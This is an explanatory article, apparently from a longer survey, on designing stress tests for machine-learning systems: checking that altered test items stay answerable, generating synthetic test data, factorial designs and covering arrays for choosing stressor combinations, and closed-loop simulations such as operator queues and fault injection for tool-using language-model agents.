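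*SnapBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching with a phone photo and a question, tested whether people could still identify the target in 750 severely altered pictures, about 50 for each of 15 alterations. They could identify it in 95% of the pictures altered by compression, motion blur or rotation, but in only 10% of those altered by mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling or cropping. The paper attributes 89% of the models' losses under these last five alterations to evidence missing from the pictures. A developer who blamed the model for those losses would be trying to fix a problem that no model could solve.

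Stacked alterations make this worse, because each may remove the evidence that the other left, and the damage then looks like an interaction. Suppose 98% of items stay answerable under either stressor alone but only 90% under both, and a perfect model answers every item that is still answerable. The additive prediction is 98 + 98 − 100 = 96%, but the model scores 90%, so the tester reports an interaction of −6 points even though the model has no weakness.

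Testers can guard against this by having people check a sample. In *INFACT* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about videos, three annotators checked 200 altered items for each alteration. The original answer remained correct for at least 99.5% of the answerable items under ordinary alterations, and for 94.5% when the alteration inserted misleading captions. But good results for two alterations separately are weak evidence about the two combined, so the combination needs its own check, which it may well pass. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) asked 30 volunteers to recognise what was happening in 30 video clips with both sound and picture corrupted at the highest severity, and their answers were correct about 89% of the time. It is also fairer to compare a model's score on those clips with that figure than with 100%.

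### Requested and achieved severity

With text, a tester can build the check into how the items are made. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, at five levels each. Six of the rewrites keep the correct answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh deliberately changes the label by making the question unanswerable, for instance by removing a number the solver needs, so the right response is to point this out.

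A rewritten problem enters the test only if it passes screening. For the six answer-preserving rewrites, a program checks that the numbers are unchanged. Depending on the type of rewrite, language models also check that the new text still implies the original and that any added material is irrelevant. For the unanswerable questions, a language model checks that no answer exists. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.8%) passed.

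Golsefid then measures how strong each alteration turned out to be. For five of the rewrites the measure is the share of the text that changed,

$$d = 1 - \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ the combined length of the old and new texts. Adding 100 characters to a 200-character problem gives $d = 1 - 400/500 = 0.2$. Each type of rewrite has its own bands of $d$ for levels 1 to 5. If Golsefid requested level 3 and the result falls in the band for level 2, it counts as level 2, so the curves show accuracy against achieved severity. This matters even more for combinations, since the experiment with snow and darkness showed that one setting can change a picture by different amounts depending on what else is in it. The weakness of $d$ is that it counts characters and not difficulty. A long but harmless aside scores higher than a small typo in the one word that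 matters.

The study's four models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, but their results differed clearly. Golsefid defines a *collapse* as the lowest level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its own score on unaltered problems. Under conflicting instructions, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed only at level 5, phi4-mini at level 4 and GPT-4o-mini at level 2. GPT-4o-mini was also the only model to collapse under irrelevant sentences (at level 1) or padding (at level 3).

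The curve averaged over all seven rewrites is less informative. It drops sharply at level 5, where o4-mini scores 65%, compared with 98% on clean problems. Golsefid attributes the drop to questions with impossible premises, which three of the models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. But the five kinds of unanswerable question have no natural order of severity. If Golsefid had numbered impossible premises 1 instead of 5, much of the drop would have appeared at level 1. The explanation also doesn't fit phi4-mini, which recognised 47% of the impossible premises but averaged only 41% at level 5, so other rewrites probably lowered its average. GPT-4o-mini graded all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and no human checked the grades.

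Golsefid applied one type of rewrite at a time. A tester who adds typos to a padded problem should run the acceptance check on the finished text and measure the change after each step, because the total change doesn't show how much each stressor contributed.

### Sampling a generative model

Altering records doesn't help much if there are hardly any suitable records to alter. In one test set drawn from Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes, only two records describe Black people aged 65 to 80. An accuracy estimate from two records can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

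Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a method called 3S Testing for evaluating a model on a small group. They train a generative model on the real test set, so that it learns the joint distribution of the data and can produce new records from it. They then use it to generate many labelled records from the small group, and measure the accuracy of the model under test on those records. The synthetic people all belong to that group, and their other characteristics vary according to the distribution the generator learned.

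The generator has seen only the test set, so it adds no information, but it can still help by applying relationships from the whole set, such as the one between education and income, to the small group. This makes the estimate much less noisy, but biases it if the relationships are different in that group. On groups defined by two features, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 11.9 points with synthetic records and 20.3 with real ones. An error of 12 points can still make a good model look mediocre.

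The generator may also be wrong, so van Breugel and colleagues train $K$ of them from different random starting points and evaluate the model on records from each. If $A_k$ is the accuracy on the records from generator $k$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (A_k - \hat\mu)^2,$$

and the interval runs from $\hat\mu - 2\hat\sigma$ to $\hat\mu + 2\hat\sigma$. With five or ten generators, these intervals contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real records, and they were narrower. But all the generators learn from the same records. If those records misrepresent the group, the generators may agree closely on a wrong answer. To save computing time, the other experiments use a single generator and so have no such interval.

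The same method can simulate a changed population. The tester picks some variables $x_c$, gives them a new distribution $p_{\text{new}}$, and lets the generator fill in the remaining variables $x_r$, usually including the label, as before:

$$p_{\text{shifted}}(x) = p(x_r \mid x_c)\; p_{\text{new}}(x_c).$$

Testing two stressors together requires two variables in $x_c$, such as age and cancer stage. The tester has to supply their joint distribution, including how many of the older patients have late-stage tumours.

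Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on cancer patients, using American data for training and British data as the ground truth. Knowing only how a few features such as age and stage were distributed in Britain, they estimated the accuracy of seven models there with an average error of 2.3 points. Using the American test results unchanged gave an error of 25.8 points, and the best of three methods that used the full unlabelled British records gave 20.1. The synthetic data also ranked the models correctly. The method worked here because the chosen features apparently related to everything else similarly in both countries, which nobody could have confirmed without British labels.

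When the team shifted single features without any knowledge of the target population, average errors on five datasets ranged from 2.0 to 5.6 points. Shifting the values in the real records instead gave errors of 3.3 to 19.3 points. The real records gave lower errors only in the American cancer data, for large downward shifts (2.6 points against 5.5). Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method can fail when there are very few records. Generators also tend to do badly in the tails of a distribution.

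Generators can make images too. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, distinguish between generating a full picture, inserting an object into a real one, and editing or translating an existing picture. The last could mean changing the weather in a street scene or one feature of a medical scan. The tester usually labels the result with whatever they asked for, but that label can be wrong, because a generator asked for a truck in fog may produce fog and no recognisable truck.

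### Writing the mechanism by hand

A tester who writes the mechanism that generates the data also knows the correct answers. In computer graphics, for example, the program that draws a scene already has the position of every object. In finance, the mechanism is a set of equations. *FinStressTS* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test software that forecasts financial returns. Real markets mix many influences and run only once, so testers can't tell from a bad forecast which influence caused it.

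FinStressTS has six families of environments, each with five settings, for a total of 30 environments. In two families, volatility persists, either from day to day or over weeks and months. The others have extreme values, abrupt switches between market regimes, jumps that trigger more jumps, and quiet stretches broken by bursts of activity. Each environment contains 50 related series of 2,000 steps. The forecaster trains on the first 60% of the steps, and in the final 20% it predicts each value from the 96 before it.

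The main equations for day-to-day volatility are

$$r_t = \sigma_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha r_{t-1}^2 + \beta \sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

where $r_t$ is an unexpected movement, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance at time $t$. A large movement today makes large movements more likely tomorrow, and the sum $\alpha + \beta$ controls how long the turbulence lasts. Given the past, the true distribution of the next movement is normal with variance $\sigma_t^2$. No real dataset offers that.

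Sun and colleagues report that simple models beat Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, at predicting the next value. By a count of their results, a one-line formula that predicts the next value as a constant plus a multiple of the last one had the lowest error in 27 of the 30 environments. They interpret this as robustness beating expressiveness. But because the mechanism is known, the best achievable error can be calculated. In the equations above, only the size of the next movement is predictable, not its direction, so the best forecast is a constant. For normally distributed data, its average absolute error, divided by the standard deviation as in the benchmark, is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$. Repeating the last value should give an error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 1.128. In the baseline environment, the one-line formula scored 0.797 and repeating the last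 value scored 1.127.

So in that environment the simple formula was already about as good as a forecast can be, and more flexible models could only do worse, by fitting noise. The same is true of the other volatility family and the family with extreme values. The result is a useful warning about overfitting, but it is little evidence of how well flexible models do when the data contain real patterns.

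The scores also can't show which environment is hardest. The average error is divided by the standard deviation, and rare huge values raise the standard deviation more than the average error. This makes the extreme environment look easier: the formula's error was 0.50 in the environment named "worst-case tails", compared with 0.77 with heavy tails.

In 24 of 30 environments, a network called DeepAR was best at forecasting the whole distribution of the next value. DeepAR predicts a bell curve whose width changes over time, which is also how the two volatility families work. A more flexible model, TSFlow, overtook it in some environments with regime switches or bursts, but Sun and colleagues found that flexible models needed two to three times as much data. The tester's choice of mechanisms therefore strongly influences which forecaster does best.

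The tester also has to decide how stressors combine. In the family with extreme values, Sun and colleagues add occasional outliers to series that already have clustered volatility, but leave the outliers out of the variance equation, so each crash is over the next day. If the outliers entered that equation, each crash would start a turbulent period, and the same two stressors would give the forecaster a different and perhaps harder test. Testers can seldom tell from data alone which version is right for rare events. Sun and colleagues leave richer mixtures, such as regime switches with heavy tails and jumps, for future work.

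### Separating a changed population from faulty data

A company that sees its data change may want to reproduce that exact change in a test. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the company first has to know the cause. The paper's main example is a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, the recorded listening activity drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a *join*, the database operation that matches users to their listening records, may have failed for some users and filled in zeros. The data look alike in both cases, but a failed join doesn't make subscribers leave.

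Existing methods assume one cause or the other. *Importance weighting* assumes the population changed, and gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. *Optimal transport* assumes only the recorded values changed, and matches new records to old ones to borrow their labels. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared the methods' estimates of the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The table shows the average error.

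| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds. When both changes happen at once, each does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two causes separately, starting from old records whose outcomes are known. If the company's logs show that the join now fails for half of the users, they make it fail for a random half of the old records and fill in zeros just as the live system does. To imitate the new population, they weight each old record by

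$$w = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(a)}{P_{\text{old}}(a)},$$

where $a$ stands for variables that the fault has not touched, such as age and country. Leaving out listening activity is essential here, because otherwise the weights would treat the false zeros as a real change in behaviour. Finally they run the model on the altered records and score it against the old outcomes. This is a form of altering real records, with the labels under better control than usual, though it assumes that people with the same $a$ still behave as they did before.

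On 12 public datasets with both a changed population and missing values, synthetic test data that reproduced both problems gave F1 estimates that were off by 2.6 points on average. The average error was 3.8 points when the data reproduced only the population change, 4.0 when it reproduced only the missing values, and 4.8 when no change was assumed. Reproducing both was also best in most other comparisons, but assuming no change was slightly better for F1 on loan defaults with missing values.

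The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. The tester restores one faulty component, keeps the new population and the other faults in place, and compares the scores. In a simulated 12-week case with five faults, always fixing the most conspicuous fault would have been a poor strategy. A failed join affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the units of some money amounts, but when the population change was ignored, the estimated benefit of this repair was slightly negative. In week 12, repairing an out-of-date activity table would have lowered the F1 score.

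These results come from simulated faults in tables of data, and the main experiments assume that the company has correctly identified every fault. With four faults at once, the errors grew as the team left more of the faults unidentified. In week 8 of the streaming case, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of people leaving nearly doubled, and neither the weights nor the reproduced faults captured the drop.

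### Choosing a method

The methods trade control and reach against realism.

| | Altering real records | Sampling a generative model | Writing the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact settings, but the effect of each depends on order and on the other stressors | Good for variables in the dataset, none for those outside it | Complete |
| Realism | High for the record, variable for the alteration | High where data are plentiful | Limited to what the tester wrote |
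| Certainty of the label | High if people check the joint condition | Moderate, since the generator makes the label | Complete within the mechanism |
| Reach beyond the data | New conditions for existing records | Mostly new mixtures of familiar cases | Unlimited, but increasingly speculative |

For most combined tests, altering real records is the sensible place to start, because a person can check whether the result is fair. A generative model is worth the extra effort when a group is too small to test directly but resembles the rest of the data. Hand-written mechanisms are most useful for conditions that have never been recorded and for finding out why a system fails, provided the tester tries more than one plausible mechanism.

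Testers can also create the same condition in two ways. If a detector fails to find trucks both in real photographs with artificial fog added and in a foggy scene drawn by a graphics program, the failure is unlikely to be a quirk of either kind of fog.

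## Choosing which combinations to test

Ten stressors with three levels each (absent, mild and severe) can combine in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways. Measuring a single interaction to within 3 points takes about 2,700 items per condition, so testing every combination at that precision would take about 159 million runs. Testers therefore have to run a small selection, and the best selection depends on whether they want to measure effects or only find failures.

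### Full and fractional factorial designs

A *full factorial design* runs every combination of levels, as Jadhav and colleagues did with their 27 types of prompt. The tester can then estimate every interaction, including those among three or more factors. A *fractional factorial design* runs a balanced subset of those combinations. It needs fewer runs but causes *aliasing*, meaning the tester can't tell certain effects apart because they would change the results in the same way.

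Suppose a tester has three stressors (fog, a dirty lens and darkness) and runs four of the eight combinations: no stressor, and each of the three pairs. The classifier scores 98% on clean pictures and 88% under every pair. Perhaps each stressor lowers the score by 5 points and the losses add up, or perhaps fog is harmless, while dirt and darkness each lower it by 10 points, whether alone or together. Both explanations fit all four scores, so the effect of fog is aliased with the interaction of dirt and darkness. Repeating the same four conditions wouldn't show which explanation is right, but testing in fog alone would, because the score would be 93% under the first and 98% under the second.

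Larger fractions have milder aliasing. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to study five changes to the design and training of a small language model, which he labels G, M, S, E and H. He coded each change as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and ran the 16 of 32 combinations that satisfy

$$x_G\, x_M\, x_S\, x_E\, x_H = +1.$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_G$ gives $x_G = x_M x_S x_E x_H$, because $x_G^2 = 1$. The effect of G is therefore aliased with the four-way interaction of the other changes, and each two-way interaction is aliased with a three-way one. This is usually acceptable if high-order interactions are small, but the results from this design can't show whether they are. Sengupta also notes that a measured effect near zero could result from two large effects with opposite signs canceling out.

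He trained each of the 16 models twice. The largest single effect lowered the model's prediction error by 0.098, compared with a total error of about 3.68 for the all-five model. If the three-way interactions are negligible, the largest two-way interaction was about 0.024.

All 32 training runs contribute equally to each of these estimates, so no single condition can distort them as much as a faulty clean score could in the studies of typing errors and prompts. But the estimates are averages over the settings of the other factors, which may not be what the tester wants. Change G alone improved the unmodified model by 0.019 in one run, but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. Similarly, the average effect of fog across many bad conditions may differ a lot from its effect on an otherwise normal day.

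### Covering arrays

A tester who wants only to find failures, not to estimate anything, just needs every dangerous combination to occur in at least one test. A *covering array*, written $CA(N; t, k, v)$, is a table with $N$ rows (the tests) and $k$ columns (the factors), each with $v$ levels, in which every set of $t$ columns contains all $v^t$ combinations of their levels at least once. It is also an *orthogonal array* if every set of $t$ columns contains each combination equally often.

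This array covers every pair of levels among four factors:

| Test | Light | Rain | Sensor fault | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | None | Sparse |
| 2 | Day | Light | Noisy | Dense |
| 3 | Day | Heavy | Dead | Normal |
| 4 | Dusk | None | Noisy | Normal |
| 5 | Dusk | Light | Dead | Sparse |
| 6 | Dusk | Heavy | None | Dense |
| 7 | Night | None | Dead | Dense |
| 8 | Night | Light | None | Normal |
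| 9 | Night | Heavy | Noisy | Sparse |

The four factors have 81 combinations and 54 pairs of levels, and nine tests cover every pair. Suppose a car copes with any two of night, heavy rain and a dead sensor, but crashes when all three coincide. Each pair appears in the table (in tests 9, 7 and 3), but the three never appear together, so the car passes all nine tests. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations. A tester worried about night, heavy rain and a dead sensor together can swap the labels "noisy" and "dead" throughout the table, which puts that combination into test 9 without losing any pair.

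The array can't measure interactions either, because nine scores are just enough to estimate an average and two effects for each of the four factors. If the car fails test 7, the cause could be the night, the dead sensor, the dense traffic or some combination of them, and the tester needs more tests to find out which.

For the ten factors at the start, 18 tests are enough. Each factor gets a different ordered pair of column numbers from the table, such as (1, 3) or (2, 2). There are 16 such pairs, which is more than the ten needed. In the first nine tests, the factor takes its levels from the column given by its first number, and in the next nine, from the column given by its second. Any two factors use different columns in at least one half, and that half includes all nine combinations of their levels.

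The number of tests needed to cover every $t$-way combination of $k$ factors with $v$ levels each grows roughly in proportion to $v^t \log k$, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding levels or raising $t$ requires many. In one example, 33 tests cover every three-way combination of 34 on-off factors, which have 17 billion full combinations. Random tests also cover most combinations, but covering the last few takes many more tests. For all three-way combinations of ten four-level factors, a covering array needs 151 tests and random selection needs more than 900.

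Testers can also measure how much of this an existing test set already covers. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *combinatorial coverage* of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in $D$ and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid ones. The nine tests above have a coverage of 1 for pairs, 1/3 for three-way combinations and 1/9 for four-way ones. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the uncovered share to help estimate the risk that remains after testing. It is a weak guide to that risk by itself, because it counts a combination that occurs daily the same as one that occurs once a century.

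### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

The argument for testing only small values of $t$ is that most recorded software faults involved few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The later NIST guide adds network-security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the percentage of faults that needed at most the stated number of conditions.

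| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs would have exposed between 53% and 97% of the faults, and no fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

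These records probably understate how often complicated failures occur. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and a failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce and therefore hard to describe. However, some of the high counts may be too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered whenever a browser or server report left this unclear.

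Results also vary within a single system. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of certain flaws in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

### Whether the argument holds for learned models

These low numbers might be explained by how few variables most conditions in ordinary programs depend on. The NIST guide reports that of 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in aircraft software, 74% contained one variable and 94% at most two. To trigger a fault behind such a condition, a test needs the right values only for those variables and any the program checked earlier to get there. A neural network usually computes its output from all of its inputs together, so there is no similar reason to expect six factors to be enough.

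Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose variables have few discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Stressors on learned models often violate both conditions. Fog and noise vary continuously, and stressors that start at different times can have a different effect from stressors that start together.

To use a continuous factor in a covering array, the tester has to divide it into bins and choose a value to represent each. In one of the guide's examples, a program fails when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. If the tester uses 250 to represent "high volume", the combination of low pressure and high volume counts as covered, but the test misses the fault. With a learned model, there may be no sharp boundary, and accuracy may fall gradually, for example as fog gets thicker. It then makes sense to test each bin at its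 severe end, because a pass there also covers the rest of the bin if accuracy falls steadily with severity.

When performance declines gradually, separate losses can add up to a failure without any interaction between factors, so it may take many factors to cause one. For example, if a classifier passes as long as it loses no more than 8 points, and each of ten stressors lowers its score by 2, any five together make it fail but no four do.

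A covering array would find this failure easily, because its tests activate many stressors at once. In the 18 tests above, two thirds of the levels are mild or severe, so an average test has between six and seven active stressors. But having so many active at once is a problem if the aim is to learn which pairs are dangerous. The ordinary image classifiers that Mason and colleagues tested rarely beat chance with five or six alterations, and when a classifier fails nearly every test, the results don't distinguish dangerous pairs from harmless ones.

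For such models it is better to test each pair with all other stressors absent. Ten stressors with three levels each then require 201 conditions: one clean, 20 with one stressor and 180 with two. That is many more than 18, but it measures every two-way interaction directly and is still only 0.3% of the full set. Each condition also needs many items, because a learned model under a given pair of stressors fails on only some of them, whereas a single test often exposes a fault in ordinary code.

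There is little evidence on how often learned models fail only under three or more stressors. The rough split of GPT-4o-mini's results with JSON suggested that pairs of stressors explained most of its shortfall, but those results cover only one model and one kind of prompt.

### Coverage of training and test data

For machine learning, the combinations that are possible in principle may matter less than those the model has seen. Cody and colleagues therefore use *set-difference coverage*,

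$$1 - \frac{|D_{\text{test}}^t \cap D_{\text{train}}^t|}{|D_{\text{test}}^t|},$$

which is the share of combinations in the test data that never occur in the training data. A value of 0 means that the training data contain them all, and a value of 1 that they contain none.

In one study, a network trained on upright handwritten digits had to classify digits rotated by 15° to 90°. Each image had four factors, which were the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map that places similar-looking images near each other. At 45°, the network correctly classified 49% of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. At 15°, the figures were 96% and 81%. Checking whether the training data covers each pair is therefore a practical way to pick out hard test images.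 It requires labelled data, though, because the digit is one of the factors. A new pair often just means that a digit looks unlike any example of that digit in the training data.

The measure worked much less well as a summary of a whole dataset. At both 15° and 75°, about 7% of the pairs in the test data were new, yet accuracy fell from 95% to 20% between those angles. The share of training pairs missing from the test data did rise with the error rate, from 4% at 15° to 28% at 90°. Cody and colleagues present this correlation as refuting Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors. But Li's team had measured coverage of the neurons inside a network, and in the digit experiment the correlation disappeared when the map region was left out of the factors. The other three factors barely change when a digit turns, and coverage can only reveal differences in the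 factors the tester chose to record.

The same group also tried using coverage to decide which data people should label for training. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a method that combined coverage with the model's uncertainty gave the best results in six trials, while an established method that picks the items on which several models are most uncertain was best in seven.

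### Covering arrays in a driving simulator

Covering arrays suit discrete factors, and an optimiser can then handle the continuous ones. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues combine the two methods in a framework called Sim-ATAV, described in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018). They simulated a car that drives between parked vehicles while a pedestrian steps into the road and then turns back. The scenario's 13 discrete factors are the colours and models of five other vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and the presence of fog. The three continuous factors are the starting positions of two vehicles and the pedestrian's walking speed.

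Dividing each continuous factor into four levels gives about 31 billion combinations. An array of 47 tests covers all 2,562 pairs. Sim-ATAV runs these tests in simulation and scores each by how close the car came to the boundary between a safe run and a collision. It then takes the most promising test, keeps the discrete factors fixed and varies the continuous ones using *simulated annealing*, a search that mostly moves towards better results but sometimes accepts worse ones to avoid getting stuck. After at most 50 simulations, it moves on to the next most promising test, until it has run 200 simulations in total.

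The aim was to find near misses and very gentle collisions, because the car's simple controller made serious crashes easy to find. Over 20 trials, the combined method came closer on average to the boundary between the two than random testing with the same budget. A version that used the covering array but varied the continuous factors at random came second.

The comparison doesn't show how much the covering array itself contributed, because both versions that used it also concentrated their remaining simulations on the best early tests, while the purely random method did not. Starting with 47 random tests and refining the best of them might have worked about as well. The array does guarantee that every pair of discrete values occurs, such as a white car in fog. The framework in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos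 and colleagues, 2019) also includes lidar and radar, so it can search for failures that involve several sensors.

### Impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road, but deleting the tests that contain them can leave other combinations untested. Suppose a city closes the road in the nine-test example to most traffic at night, so dense traffic at night is impossible. Test 7 contains that pair, but it is also the only test of five other pairs, including a dead sensor at night. The tester has to replace it with two tests: one at night with no rain, a dead sensor and sparse traffic, and one by day with no rain, a dead sensor and dense traffic.

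Constraints can also imply others that nobody wrote down. If heavy rain always makes the road wet, and a wet road always lengthens the braking distance, then heavy rain with a normal braking distance is impossible as well. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, derive such consequences before they build the array. Without constraints, a formula gives the smallest number of tests that covers all pairs of on-off factors: $N$ tests are enough for up to

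$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

factors, so six tests can handle ten factors and ten tests can handle 126. Once some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice a slightly larger array is usually good enough. NIST's free tool ACTS builds arrays that respect such constraints, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*.

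Testers should also exclude combinations that make an item unanswerable. But they should hesitate to exclude combinations that only seem unlikely, since a major purpose of the test is to find failures in unexpected combinations.

### Space-filling samples and sensitivity analysis

When most factors are continuous, testing only three levels of each wastes many tests on repeated values. A *space-filling sample* spreads the tests over the whole range. In a Latin hypercube, a common type, the tester divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice exactly once. With 100 tests, each factor takes 100 different values. This variety makes it easier to find where performance starts to drop, or to fit a curve that predicts performance between the tested points. The sample may not include a particular pair of extreme values, so a tester may want to add such pairs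 by hand.

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* is useful for ranking factors by importance. It asks how much of the variation in the result $Y$ comes from each factor $X_i$, alone and in combination with others:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

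Here $X_{\sim i}$ means all factors except $X_i$. For independent factors, the difference between $S_{Ti}$ and $S_i$ is the share that involves interactions with $X_i$. A common method estimates both with $n(k+2)$ runs for $k$ factors. Ten factors and $n = 1{,}000$ require 12,000 runs, which is realistic for a fast simulator but not for road tests.

The results depend on how often the tester assumes each condition occurs. The car in the earlier example detects obstacles unless its camera and radar both fail. If each sensor fails independently half of the time, the camera alone explains a third of the variation, the radar another third, and their interaction the rest. If each fails 1% of the time, the interaction explains 98%. The car is the same in both cases, so a tester who doesn't know how often the sensors fail can't tell which result is right.

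## Simulations in which failures spread

In the designs in the last section, the tester sets the conditions, runs the system and records a score, and no test affects another. Some failures don't fit this format because they build up over time, and finding them takes a closed-loop simulation. For example, an early mistake may change what the system faces next, a second fault may arrive while the system is still handling the first, or many copies of a system may need the same service at once.

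### A queue for a shared staff

Some invented numbers show how a backlog like the one in San Francisco's blackout forms. Suppose 800 cars share 20 operators, who together clear 2,400 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds each. On a normal day the cars send 200 requests an hour, so an operator is nearly always free. Then the traffic lights fail and requests rise to 3,200 an hour, or four per car. After half an hour,

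$$(3{,}200 - 2{,}400) \times 0.5 = 400$$

cars are waiting, which is half the fleet. A new request has to wait for the 400 ahead of it, which takes 400/2,400 of an hour, or ten minutes.

A test of one car can't show this, even if repeated, because an idle operator always handles the request in 30 seconds.

Two stressors that are harmless alone can also cause a backlog together. If a smaller outage raises demand to 2,000 requests an hour, the 20 operators can keep up. If five operators lose their connection on a normal day, the other 15 can clear 1,800 requests an hour, nine times the normal demand. If both happen at once, the backlog grows by 200 requests an hour.

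So far the calculation assumes that the waiting cars don't affect demand, which is unlikely. A waiting car sends no further requests of its own, which lowers demand. But it may also block other cars, which then need help. If each waiting car changes demand by $c$ requests an hour on balance, the backlog $B$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 3{,}200 + cB - 2{,}400.$$

With $c = 0$, there are 400 cars waiting after half an hour, as before. If waiting cars only stop sending their own four requests an hour ($c = -4$), there are 173, and the backlog levels off at 200. If they block enough traffic to add two requests an hour each ($c = 2$), there are 687. The result therefore depends heavily on $c$, which nobody can learn from testing a single car.

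The harm also lasts longer than the stressor, so a test that ends when the lights come back on would miss some of it. If demand drops back to 200 an hour when 400 cars are waiting, the operators need another 11 minutes to clear the queue.

### Errors that change what comes next

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as calendars and databases, also run in a loop. The result of each call becomes part of the input for the next decision, so one mistake can lead to others.

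Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in about 7,000 runs, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs used. Agents were 22.7 percentage points more likely to call a tool outside this list if their previous call was also outside it. Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task were hard to tell apart by this measure during the first half, and clearly differed only towards the end.

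Lee concludes that deviations reinforce themselves. This is plausible, but the data are observational, and unusual calls could also cluster because some detours need several unusual tools in a row. A stronger test would be to cause an error deliberately in some runs and compare them with otherwise identical runs without the error.

In *fault injection*, a program between the agent and its tools occasionally replaces a tool's real response with an error or wrong data. This lets testers study rare faults without waiting for them to occur. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies groups of agents, notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

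The tester has to decide whether to set the fault rate per call or per task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets it per tool step, so longer tasks are more likely to meet a fault. If each step fails with probability $\lambda$, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the chance of at least one fault is 19% for a two-step task and 65% for a ten-step task. This is realistic if tools fail at random, but an agent may do worse on long tasks in such a test only because it met more faults.

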